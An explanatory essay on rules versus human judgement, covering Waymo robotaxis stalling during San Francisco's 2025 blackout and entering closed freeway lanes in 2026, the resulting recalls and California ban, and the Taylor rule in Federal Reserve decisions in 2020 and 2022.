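Human drivers follow the same rule at dark signals, but each applies it without asking anyone. A hesitant driver delays the cars behind but not drivers across the city. Human drivers swerved around Waymos that had stopped in the middle of junctions. An ambulance crew can shout at a human driver who is blocking the way. If a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's outside speaker, and take the wheel if remote staff cannot move it.

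The blackout disrupted human drivers too. Waymo says the dark signals were the main cause of gridlock across the city. Police had to direct traffic by hand, and officials advised residents to stay at home. The city's light railway and the regional trains also cut their services. Waymo says its cars crossed 7,000 dark signals without incident, but nobody has published a count of human drivers' crashes or delays to compare with the 1,593 stops. The evidence shows only that people kept moving at junctions where some driverless cars stood still. Whether they did so more safely is unknown.

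### Fewer requests or more staff

Waymo's main remedy is to let the cars decide more for themselves. Its staff now get an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a region as blacked out. Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product management, said at the hearing that cars with this information no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued that the jams could have been resolved if the cars had been free to act without the human check.

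In the invented example, the queue would disappear once the share of signals that prompt a request fell from 50 per cent to below 10 per cent. For a fleet of 1,600 cars with the same staff, that share would have to be below 5 per cent. The fleet could grow without limit only if cars never sent requests about dark signals. A person would still have to use judgement to mark the region, but that one decision would replace hundreds.

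The objection is that the cars lose the staff check when junctions are most chaotic, with police in the road and other drivers unsure whose turn it is. Waymo has not published how often staff told a waiting car not to go, so the public cannot tell how useful the check was. The remedy also applies only to dark signals. An earthquake or a flood would raise other questions, which the cars would send to the same staff.

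The supervisors pressed Waymo on its staffing. Hiring enough people to answer every request would be expensive. In the example, keeping all 800 cars moving at 50 per cent would take 200 answers a minute and so five times the staff, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. Doubling the staff would still leave 480 cars waiting six minutes each. Jain said Waymo could already add staff as demand rose, but his colleague Sam Cooper could not tell the hearing how many extra staff were hired to handle surges.

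Some of the city's other requests would cost much less. SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size, joint exercises to test them, and disclosure of where and for how long cars had stopped. Emergency officials also wanted their "avoid the area" notices to go straight into Waymo's software, which Cooper could not commit to at the hearing. Such a notice suits a fire on one street, but if it covered a third of the city, hundreds of cars would leave through the same dark junctions.

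The order in which staff answer also matters. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one waiting at a quiet corner. Smith points out that clearing a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. He speculated that poor handling of the queue had made the delays worse than the staff shortage alone would explain. Waymo has since told the city that it is setting up a way to prioritise problems.

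Smith also questions whether waiting in a traffic lane should count as a safe stop. He has pressed for a minimum standard in SAE International's definition, and argues that a car may belong at Level 3 if it stops in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't and waits for remote help. If the 640 waiting cars in the example were at the kerb, they would annoy their passengers but wouldn't hold up an ambulance. But a car at the front of a junction often has no kerb within reach, so its software would need to predict the delay before the car got there.

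### California's emergency rules

California passed AB 1777, a law on emergencies, in 2024, but its main duties applied only from 1 July 2026, after the blackout. The text published by FindLaw requires companies to staff a phone line for the emergency services and answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know the situation of all the company's cars and be able to immobilise a car, have it move as an official directs, or let the official move it. Each car also needs a two-way voice link with the same 30-second limit.

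Emergency officials may also send a *geofencing message*, which specifies an area that the cars must leave or avoid and for how long. The company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes, but the cars may take longer to leave. The California DMV, which licenses driverless cars, explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that it reworded its draft to match the law after complaints that the draft went further than the law.

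The California DMV adopted its wider regulations on 28 April 2026. Its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists training requirements for remote staff, reports on immobilised cars, and the department's power to limit the size of a company's fleet where public safety requires it. A company may lose part or all of its permit if one of its cars enters a closed zone.

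These rules would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on the phone, and they give firefighters someone who can move a car. They would have done less about the cars waiting at dark junctions, since the law sets no limit on how long a car may wait for an answer from its company.

### Later tests

In July 2026 another PG&E outage put out traffic lights in San Francisco. Waymo paused its service for an hour, according to headlines collected in PULSE's *Waymo says San Francisco service has resumed after one-hour pause* (2026). The outage affected nearly 7,000 customers, about a twentieth of the number in December. Waymo avoided a repeat of December by stopping early, with little inconvenience to passengers, but the pause makes July a weak test of whether the cars can now manage a blackout by themselves.

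Other events have stopped many cars at once without any dark signals. *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (Clark, 2026) describes how Waymos were stuck in gridlock after the fireworks for so long that some ran out of battery and needed towing. Remote advice is of little use when a car has no room to move. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) reports that several more stalled in November, when heavy rain flooded the city's streets up to three feet deep in places. By late 2026 the company had more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities.

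GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of a Fast Company investigation, reports that the mayor's office now considers driverless taxis good in normal conditions but prone to fail in unusual ones. People who argue from cruise control hold much the same view. The office therefore uses geofences to keep the taxis away from large events. The city can plan geofences for a parade or a concert, but it has no such notice of a power cut.

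## Driverless taxis at closed lanes and police hand signals in 2026

San Francisco's blackout came without warning, but road agencies plan most roadworks in advance and mark them with standard signs and cones. When Waymo opened freeways to passengers in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reported that the company also expected construction and police activity to be different on freeways.

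Over the following year, Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes or construction zones at least 24 times. The company repaired the software after the first 13, but 11 more followed. The record is a good test of whether better rules can handle exceptions one at a time, because Waymo had to describe each fault and remedy to the federal regulator.

### Closed lanes, April to November 2026

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into a planned freeway construction zone. Five more did so on 19 April. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), records that the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, told CBS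 News that the car sped up despite construction signs and lights (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Police chased the car before it left the freeway.

Waymo took its cars off the freeways again and recalled 3,871 of them. According to the filing, in the Bay Area events the software may have wrongly ranked avoiding other freeway hazards above the construction zone, failed to recognise the zone, or both. On 16 June Waymo began installing new software that recognised construction zones better, gave them a higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned closures and let remote staff do more for a car that had already entered one.

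According to the filing, freeway driving began to resume on 25 June, but Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) says it resumed on 29 July, in Phoenix. The earlier date may refer to driving without passengers.

The failures came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo's next filing lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. On 6 November Waymo had narrowed the conditions in which its cars could drive, to keep them away from closed lanes. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that on 9 November the cars still drove into a zone that workers had marked with cones. Waymo imposed further limits on 10 and 11 November.

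It is hard to tell whether the June repair helped. Waymo had 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The fleet grew in between, so the rate per freeway mile may have fallen, but Waymo doesn't publish its freeway miles. The company also kept its cars off some freeways for part of the spring, which would make the earlier count too low for a fair comparison.

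### The California ban

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November and one that tried to pass police on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*.

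The police on Interstate 280 were running a *traffic break*, in which one or more patrol cars put on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes, so that nobody can pass and a gap opens ahead for workers to clear debris or a crash. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind because the officer, swerving with the lights on, clearly did not want to be passed. The Waymo tried to go round, and Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block it with their cars and that the California Highway Patrol had no communication with the company about the incident.

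Even if Waymo answered a police call within the legal limit of 30 seconds, a car travelling at 70 mph (31 m/s) would cover more than 900 metres in that time, so it is easy to see why the officers used their cars. Remote assistance has a similar problem. Andrew Hawkins, transport editor of The Verge, told KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026) that the delay in reaching remote staff becomes a big issue at 70 mph. Most of that delay is the time a person takes to respond. Based on Waymo's published transmission times, sending a question and receiving the answer takes about 0.3 seconds, in which the car travels nine metres. If the person needs ten seconds to look at the pictures and decide, the car travels another 310 metres. In the blackout, a car could at least stand still until the answer came.

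California's DMV called Waymo's cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and stressed that they had entered construction zones again after the company's corrective actions earlier in the year. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban covers both driverless testing and paid rides, and will last until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The order became public on 17 November, and Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in its other freeway markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

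On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. The interim remedy for closed lanes was to keep the cars off freeways, and at the end of November Waymo was still working on a permanent one. Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy* reports that freeway tests continue with trained specialists at the wheel, and that nobody knows when passengers can ride there without a specialist. The taxis still run on ordinary streets, where they make most of the company's half a million or more weekly trips.

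### How driving software ranks hazards

Driving software has to work out what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, and choose a path. Engineers generally use learned models for the first two jobs. These are programs that have adjusted themselves to fit a very large number of recorded examples, and their output is a set of probabilities, such as a 90 per cent chance that an orange object is a traffic cone. The part that chooses the path then compares the possible paths. A common method, much like the one in ACAS X, is to add up penalties multiplied by their probabilities:

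cost of a path = Σ w · p

Here w is the penalty, or weight, for each bad outcome, and p is the estimated probability that the path leads to it. The car takes the path with the lowest expected penalty. The weights rank the hazards, whether engineers set them or another learned model supplies them.

Waymo has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. A car is driving at 30 m/s beside a lane that workers have closed with cones when a lorry ahead brakes sharply. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the lorry. The weight for a collision is 1,000, so the penalty is 20. If the car swerves between the cones, the penalty is the weight for entering a closed lane, 50, multiplied by the car's estimate of the probability that the lane is closed.

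| Weight for entering a closed lane | Estimated probability that the lane is closed | Cost of swerving | Cost of staying | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 45 | 20 | Stays |
| 50 | 30% | 15 | 20 | Swerves into the closed lane |
| 15 | 100% | 15 | 20 | Swerves into the closed lane |

In the second row, the software failed to recognise the closure, while in the third it recognised the closure but ranked it too low. Both faults produce the same event, so Waymo's engineers might find it hard to tell which one caused a given car's behaviour.

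Neither fault is easy to fix. Engineers could raise the weight until no car crossed a line of cones, but road crews often direct traffic through a gap in the cones, and a car that stopped there would block the road. Swerving into an empty closed lane is also sometimes better than hitting a lorry. Engineers can improve recognition by training the models on more closures, but a model learns best to recognise closures similar to its examples, and closures vary. The April cars missed ramp signs and the May cars went between cones. According to Tiền Phong, some of the autumn closures were marked by patrol cars or construction vehicles.

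Philip Koopman had blamed Waymo's handling of the blackout on management, but he attributes its cars' trouble with subtle details, such as a gap between two cones, to a change in software. Clubic's *Mais pourquoi les robotaxis de Waymo galèrent-ils autant sur l'autoroute ?* reports his view that these details have been tripping up the cars since Waymo moved to "end-to-end" software, which learns from examples instead of following rules written by engineers. Such software can go wrong when something familiar appears in an unfamiliar setting. If he is right, engineers may have no single weight to raise and would have to change the training, then test what else has changed. However, Waymo's filings still describe its faults in terms of priorities, so the software probably contains some form of ranking.

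### A school bus, a flood and the limits of a repair

An earlier recall shows how a learned model and a ranked priority can combine badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This did not cause the problem until a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus with its red lights flashing, but drove on while children might still have been crossing, because the software calculated that the cars might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.

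In November 2025, Waymo stopped its software from ranking "get out of the way" above "stay stopped for a school bus". No collision had resulted, though police had issued 12 citations. The fix settles the order of those two priorities in that situation, but a system with 20 priorities has 190 possible pairs, and the right order for some of them depends on the circumstances. Engineers cannot test every pair in every setting, and a later change to the prediction model can expose a conflict that earlier tests missed.

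Waymo's school-bus repair may not have worked even for school buses. NHTSA opened its first inquiry after a media report of a Waymo passing in front of a stopped school bus. In November 2026 it opened another, covering nearly 3,000 cars. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations in question happened after Waymo said it had installed the repair.

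On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo responded the same day by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding, while it worked on a permanent fix. Like the freeway ban, this interim remedy shrinks the operational design domain. It relies on people at Waymo predicting where the water will be, rather than on the software getting better at recognising or ranking anything.

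### An officer hidden by traffic

The second recall of November 2026 concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a crash on 8 May 2026 in which a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal. Traffic crossing the junction then hid the officer from the car. When the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Tiền Phong reports that Waymo knows of no other collision caused by this fault. The company began updating the cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

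A human driver in the same position would not have seen the officer either, but would have remembered the order and assumed it still applied. The software either followed the order only while it could see the officer or stopped following it too soon.

The obvious new rule is to obey a stop signal until an officer gives a different one, but a car could then wait indefinitely at an open junction if a lorry blocked its view of the officer leaving. A time limit helps only if somebody knows how long such traffic control lasts. Human drivers use other evidence, such as whether the drivers beside them are still waiting. Hogan argues that driving is as much this kind of social behaviour as it is a set of rules, and expects companies to solve such cases only as their cars encounter them.

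### Which task failed

The taxis failed at different combinations of noticing, deciding and acting in time. The software seems to have controlled the cars' movements properly throughout, so they steered accurately into places they should not have entered.

| Event | Noticing | Deciding |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Worked, since the cars stopped or were stopping | Failed, since they then drove on to clear the way |
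| Phoenix ramps, April 2026 | Failed to recognise the closure signs | Went on as if the road were open |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Worked | Failed, since the car slowed but did not stop |
| Officer's signal, May 2026 | Worked, then lapsed when traffic hid the officer | Failed once the signal was out of sight |
| Bay Area cones, May 2026 | Failed, or worked and lost to a wrong ranking | Failed in the second case |
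| Closed lanes, October and November 2026 | Failed, according to press accounts | Drove on in the closed lane |
| Traffic break, November 2026 | Unclear | Failed, since the car tried to pass the police |

In the traffic break, the software may have detected the patrol cars accurately enough but treated them as slow vehicles, which a car would normally overtake. Better cameras would not fix that, because the software would need to recognise the purpose of the manoeuvre, as Hogan did the first time he encountered a traffic break.

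In all of these cases, the software failed to detect that it could not handle the situation and request help in time. Unlike at San Francisco's dark junctions, its confidence was high enough for it to keep driving. A human backup who acts only when the software requests help cannot correct this kind of error. The people who did intervene, such as the officers on Interstate 280, had noticed the problem themselves.

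### Crashes per mile

The main argument for Waymo's software is that it seldom hurts anyone. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 per cent fewer crashes that cause an injury. Its cars have now covered 271.3 million miles without a driver, according to TechRadar's *Waymo pulls driverless taxis from all US highways*.

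These comparisons divide crashes by miles driven, for the fleet and for people, and most of the difficulty is in choosing comparable human drivers. A Waymo team led by Kristofer Kusano published a peer-reviewed comparison in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covering 56.7 million miles through January of that year. The team took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it used police crash records and state estimates of miles driven, for the same kinds of vehicle and road in the same places. Many minor human crashes are never reported to the police, so researchers usually adjust the injury figures to account for them.

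The team found that Waymo had significantly fewer crashes than human drivers with an injury, an airbag firing or a suspected serious injury. The largest reduction was at junctions, where collisions between vehicles that hurt someone were 96 per cent less frequent (margin of error 87 to 99 per cent). Waymo did not do significantly worse than people in any of the 11 types of crash the team examined.

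Insurance claims show a similar advantage. In a study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re found that Waymo's cars had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than would be expected from human drivers. Unlike crash counts, liability claims reflect who was at fault. The advantage was only slightly smaller against drivers of recent cars with modern safety features, so Waymo's newer fleet cannot explain much of it.

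The Los Angeles Times analysed federal data in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles had tripled in a year as the company added cars.

Critics object that Waymo's own staff or partners did most of the detailed comparisons with human drivers, but the crash reports are public and outsiders can repeat much of the work. They also point out that the human average includes drunk, exhausted and speeding drivers, so a sober, careful driver might come much closer to Waymo's record. That is a fair point about how good the software is, but the average of all drivers is the more relevant comparison for a passenger choosing between a Waymo and the rest of the traffic.

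The evidence on deaths has a more serious gap. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo is close to that mileage, but people have died in crashes involving its cars, including one in San Francisco in January 2025 in which a speeding driver hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The average rate would produce only about three deaths over 271 million miles, so one death more or less changes the result a great deal.

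The figures also combine many versions of the software. A new release can introduce a fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses, and the miles driven by earlier versions provide little evidence about that fault. Waymo also pauses in blackouts and avoids roads that are likely to flood, while the human figures include people who had to drive home in those conditions.

The evidence is weakest for freeways. The 2025 study ended ten months before passengers could first ride in driverless taxis on freeways, and the share of miles driven on freeways since then is unknown. Comparisons on city streets cannot show whether the cars are safer than human drivers at 65 mph.

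### Safer on average, worse at some scenes

Most injury crashes happen in ordinary traffic, to drivers who look away, misjudge a gap or drive too fast. Software can prevent a large share of them because it never gets drunk, tired or distracted by a phone. Closed lanes are rarer, and entering one seldom causes an injury. A driverless fleet can therefore be much worse than human drivers at closures with little effect on its average injury rate.

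Take some more invented numbers. Human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, and the fleet has 82 per cent fewer, or 0.72. Each car meets a closed lane 20 times per million miles. A human driver enters one closure in 10,000 by mistake, while the software enters one in 100, and one entry in 20 hurts somebody. The software's injury rate from closures is then

20 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.01 per million miles

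The human rate is a hundredth of that. Closures account for about 1.4 per cent of the fleet's injury crashes. The fleet has 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and that figure would rise only slightly if the software never entered a closure. Even if the cars drove into every closure they met, they would still have 57 per cent fewer.

The risk to road workers looks different. If 1,000 of these cars passed a crew's closure in a night, ten would drive into it. With human drivers, one car would do so every ten nights. Everyone who uses the roads shares the gains, but the extra danger falls on a small group, the road workers. In his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, Koopman argued that a better average is not enough if a company achieves it by moving risk onto vulnerable people, or if its cars do things that would count as negligence in a human driver.

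Real crews face far fewer than ten cars a night, and the true error rates may be much closer to those of human drivers. Nobody has published a count of how often human drivers enter closed lanes, and about 900 people a year die in crashes in American work zones, most of them in vehicles rather than on foot. Surveys of American bus drivers suggest that human drivers also pass stopped school buses illegally more than 40 million times in a school year, and Waymo's safety board looked at human rates of improper passing before it decided on the 2025 recall. Most drivers probably do handle these scenes, since the great majority stop for a bus, but that doesn't mean the software is worse per encounter.

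Waymo's 11 closed-lane events in the autumn caused no collisions, but this is also weak evidence of safety. If each entry had a one-in-four chance of causing a crash, 11 entries would still pass without one about 4 per cent of the time. The true chance is probably far lower than one in four, but 11 events are too few to establish that.

The failures also came in clusters, with 15 of the 24 events on three days. The cars in each cluster ran much the same software. As in the blackout, one cause affected many cars at once. A Waymo that follows another into a closed lane is likely to repeat the same mistake until someone at the company intervenes.

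The freeway ban lets California keep most of the benefit of driverless taxis while removing the setting where the cars have failed. The ban inconveniences passengers. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that it could change the length and price of trips compared with Uber and Lyft. Some passengers will take a slower route through city streets, and others will choose a human driver who can use the freeway. Whether the second group is now safer depends on Waymo's freeway-only crash rate, which the company has not published.

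## Interest-rate rules and central bankers' judgement

Waymo can tell within a few weeks of driving whether a repair has worked, because its cars pass so many closed lanes. A central bank has only one economy to learn from, and may wait ten years between recessions. Its main tool is a short-term interest rate. Raising the rate makes borrowing more expensive, so households and firms spend less and prices rise more slowly, though most of the effect takes a year or more. In the United States, a committee of the Federal Reserve (the Fed) meets eight times a year to set a target range for the federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight.

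The committee has weeks to think between meetings, hundreds of economists to advise it, and freedom to weigh any fact it likes, so this is where human judgement should be most likely to beat a formula. Economists have nevertheless long proposed rules, and *Rules Versus Discretion* (Taylor, 2017) traces the idea to Adam Smith and David Ricardo. In the twentieth century Milton Friedman wanted the money supply to grow by the same percentage every year, partly because he thought the Fed's mistakes had deepened the Great Depression. A more influential argument for rules assumes that central bankers are competent and mean well.

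### Why a good policymaker might want a rule

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a policymaker who always takes the best available decision can end up worse off than one who must follow a rule. In one of their examples, the government would prefer that nobody built on a flood plain, and says it will not pay for flood defences. Once houses are there, however, it makes sense to protect them. Builders foresee this and go ahead, and the government pays for dams it never wanted. A law against building there would have left everyone better off.

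Inflation can work in the same way. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when inflation turns out as people expected. It falls by one point for every point of extra inflation, because workers have agreed their wages in advance and become cheaper to employ:

unemployment = 5 − (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank dislikes inflation and would like unemployment to be 3 per cent. Its loss, which it wants to keep as small as possible, is

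loss = (unemployment − 3)² + inflation²

The bank promises zero inflation. If people believe it, the bank can keep its promise or break it.

| Inflation people expect | What the bank does | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Keeps its promise of 0% | 5% | 4 |
| 0% | Breaks it and allows 1% | 4% | 2 |
| 2% | Allows 2% | 5% | 8 |
| 2% | Insists on 0% | 7% | 16 |

Breaking the promise halves the loss, so a bank that is free to choose will break it. But people learn to expect inflation. If they expect 1 per cent, the bank's best choice is 1.5 per cent, and if they expect 1.5, its best choice is 1.75. Inflation and expectations stop rising at 2 per cent, where the bank no longer gains from a surprise. Unemployment is then back at 5 per cent, and the loss is twice what it would have been if the bank had been unable to break its promise. Getting tough at that point makes things worse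 for a while, as the last row shows.

Economists call this *time inconsistency*, because the best plan stops being the best choice once people have acted on it. Drivers don't face this problem on a motorway, because the cones stay in the same place whatever a driver has promised to do.

The example depends on a central bank that wants unemployment lower than it can sustain. In *Making Discretion in Monetary Policy More Rule-Like* (2017), Frederic Mishkin, a former governor of the Fed, doubts that central bankers want this. He points out that they know surprises cannot lower unemployment for long, and thinks the temptation comes from politicians who press them for low interest rates. He also describes the opposite temptation. When interest rates are at zero and inflation is too low, a central bank can encourage spending by promising to keep rates low even after inflation recovers, but once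 inflation does recover, the bank will be tempted to raise them.

### The Taylor rule

The best-known rule for interest rates comes from John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, who presented it at a conference in 1992. Taylor (2021), in *Simple monetary rules*, recalls that the ideal rule in his research had hundreds of variables, and that nobody with experience of government would have used it. He looked for something simpler that worked nearly as well, and found that two variables were enough:

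rate = inflation + 2 + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The *output gap* is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its potential, the most it can produce without pushing up inflation. The 2 inside the brackets is the inflation target. The other 2 is the *neutral real rate*, the interest rate, after subtracting inflation, that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. When inflation is on target and the output gap is zero, the rule gives an interest rate of 4 per cent.

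If inflation rises from 2 to 4 per cent, the rule raises the interest rate from 4 to 7 per cent. The rate has to rise by more than inflation because borrowers care about what a loan costs after inflation. If it rose by only one point, borrowing would become cheaper in real terms just as prices were rising faster.

The rule resembles cruise control, and Taylor's 2017 paper mentions the economist A. W. Phillips, who applied engineers' proportional and integral control to the economy in 1954. Taylor's rule is the proportional part. It responds to the present error in inflation and output, and its fixed neutral rate of 2 per cent corresponds to the throttle setting that a car needs on a flat road. If that number is wrong, the error lasts. For example, if the true neutral rate is 0.5 per cent and there is no output gap, the rule will keep money too tight until inflation falls to −1 per cent, the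 only level at which it sets a real rate of 0.5 per cent.

Other rules behave more like the integral part. A *first-difference rule* adjusts last quarter's interest rate, so it needs no estimate of the neutral rate. A *price-level rule* adds up all the past shortfalls in inflation and aims to make up for them, as cruise control does with the distance a car has lost on a hill.

### Spring 2020

In the spring of 2020 governments closed much of the economy to slow the spread of Covid-19. With inflation of about 1 per cent and an output gap of about −10 per cent, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 1 + 2 − 0.5 − 5, or −2.5 per cent. A central bank cannot set rates that low, because people would withdraw their money and hold cash. A few, such as the Swiss National Bank, have gone slightly below zero, but the Fed treats zero as the floor.

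*Economic and Financial Conditions* (2020), which the Federal Reserve's staff prepared for the committee at the end of May, gives a rate of −2.2 per cent for the third quarter under Taylor's 1993 rule. The staff used a neutral real rate of 0.5 per cent; Taylor's original 2 per cent would have given −0.7. With inflation at 0.9 per cent, their result implies an output gap of about −6 per cent. A first-difference rule gave +1.97 per cent for the same quarter and +3.96 for the next, because it responds to changes in the gap and the staff expected the economy to begin recovering, although unemployment would still have been above 9 per cent. The two rules therefore gave third-quarter rates about four points apart from the same forecast.

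The forecast itself was hardly reliable. The staff expected an unemployment rate of 18 per cent for May, and the official figure a week later was 13.3. They thought a second wave of the virus, with unemployment of about 13 per cent at the end of the year, was as plausible as their main forecast of about 9. They also had to guess how much of the lost output counted as a gap. Cheaper loans will not fill the tables of a restaurant that the government has closed, so perhaps potential output has fallen too. In the second-wave scenario, they assumed that about 1.4 points of unemployment reflected such a fall. That leaves a difference of roughly 2.5 points between the scenarios in the unemployment that counts towards the gap. By the usual rule of thumb, a point of unemployment goes with two points of output, so the interest rate given by the Taylor rule would differ by another 2.5 points.

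In March 2020 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee cut its rate from just above 1.5 per cent to nearly zero at two unscheduled meetings, on 3 and 15 March. On the figures available then, with inflation around 1.7 per cent and the economy close to its potential, Taylor's formula gave a rate of about 3.5 per cent. The first official estimate of output to include the lockdowns came out on 29 April, so people learned of the emergency from the news some six weeks before it could have affected the formula's result.

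A low interest rate also wasn't enough. The Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2020) describes how the pandemic had disrupted lending to households and businesses. The Fed bought government bonds on a huge scale and set up emergency lending programmes. On 23 March it announced that it would buy companies' bonds, and those companies' borrowing costs began to fall immediately, though it bought none until May. The Taylor rule only sets an interest rate, so it couldn't have produced any of these measures. A lending rule would have had to specify the borrowers in advance.

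### Early 2022

Two years later the economy had recovered and prices were rising fast. With inflation of 5 per cent and no output gap, the Taylor rule gives an interest rate of 5 + 2 + 1.5, or 8.5 per cent, but the Fed's rate was still near zero. The Federal Reserve's *Part 1* (2022), the economic half of its June report to Congress, reports inflation of 5.8 per cent over 2021, which would raise the rule's rate to 9.7 per cent.

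The rules the Fed consults gave lower figures, but all were far above the rate it had set. The Federal Reserve's *Part 2* (2022), on monetary policy, compares five rules, which gave between 4 and 7 per cent for the first quarter. They measure slack in the economy by unemployment instead of output, and use estimates of the neutral rate made at the time. With a neutral rate of 0.5 per cent and inflation of 5 per cent, Taylor's formula gives 7 per cent.

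| | Spring 2020 | Early 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor's formula with round numbers | −2.5% | 8.5% |
| The Fed's own calculations | −2.2% for the third quarter (Taylor's 1993 rule) | 4% to 7% for the first quarter (five rules) |
| The Fed's target range | 0 to 0.25% | 0 to 0.25% until mid-March |
| Effect of misjudging the output gap by two points | One point on the rate | One point on the rate |
| Could such a mistake change the conclusion? | Yes, since rules disagreed on whether to raise or cut | No, since every rule was far above the actual rate |

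Uncertainty about the output gap is a poor excuse for the delay in 2022. By then, the rules had implied higher interest rates for several quarters. In mid-2021, with inflation excluding food and energy at about 3.5 per cent, Taylor's formula with the lower neutral rate and a gap of −2 per cent gave an interest rate of 3.75 per cent. The Fed judged that the price rises came from shortages after the pandemic and would pass.

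The committee, as the human on the loop, had the rules in front of it and on this occasion overruled their warning. The Economist's *Inflation shows both the value and limits of monetary-policy rules* (2022) reported that the Fed dropped the usual section on rules from its February report to Congress, when it would have shown rates as high as 9 per cent. At least three members of Congress asked the chairman, Jerome Powell, why. The section came back in June, after the Fed had begun raising rates quickly.

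However, their judgement was not entirely free. In September 2020 the committee had said it expected to keep rates near zero until employment had fully recovered and inflation was on course to run moderately above 2 per cent for some time. This was the sort of promise Mishkin describes, made to help the economy out of a slump. Raising rates in the middle of 2021 would have broken it. The delay is therefore evidence partly against discretion and partly against a commitment the committee had made without foreseeing what would come next.

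About a year before the Fed raised rates, the rule correctly indicated that they should rise, but it is much less clear that 8.5 per cent was the right level. The Fed's rate peaked at 5.25 to 5.5 per cent in 2023, and inflation fell from about 7 per cent to under 3 by the end of that year without a recession. Inflation had also risen sharply in Britain and the euro area, where energy costs caused much of the rise, so raising US rates earlier could have prevented only part of the inflation.

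### Taylor, Mishkin and a rule in law

Taylor doesn't think anyone should follow his formula mechanically. He wrote in 1993 that the Fed "would need more than a simple policy rule" in some episodes, such as the 1987 stock market crash. He wants a strategy that people can predict. A rule helps the public understand decisions, makes it easier to resist politicians' demands for low interest rates, and provides a standard for judging the central bank before the slow effects of its decisions appear. Simple rules also do fairly well in many models of the economy, whereas rules that are ideal in one model often do badly in others.

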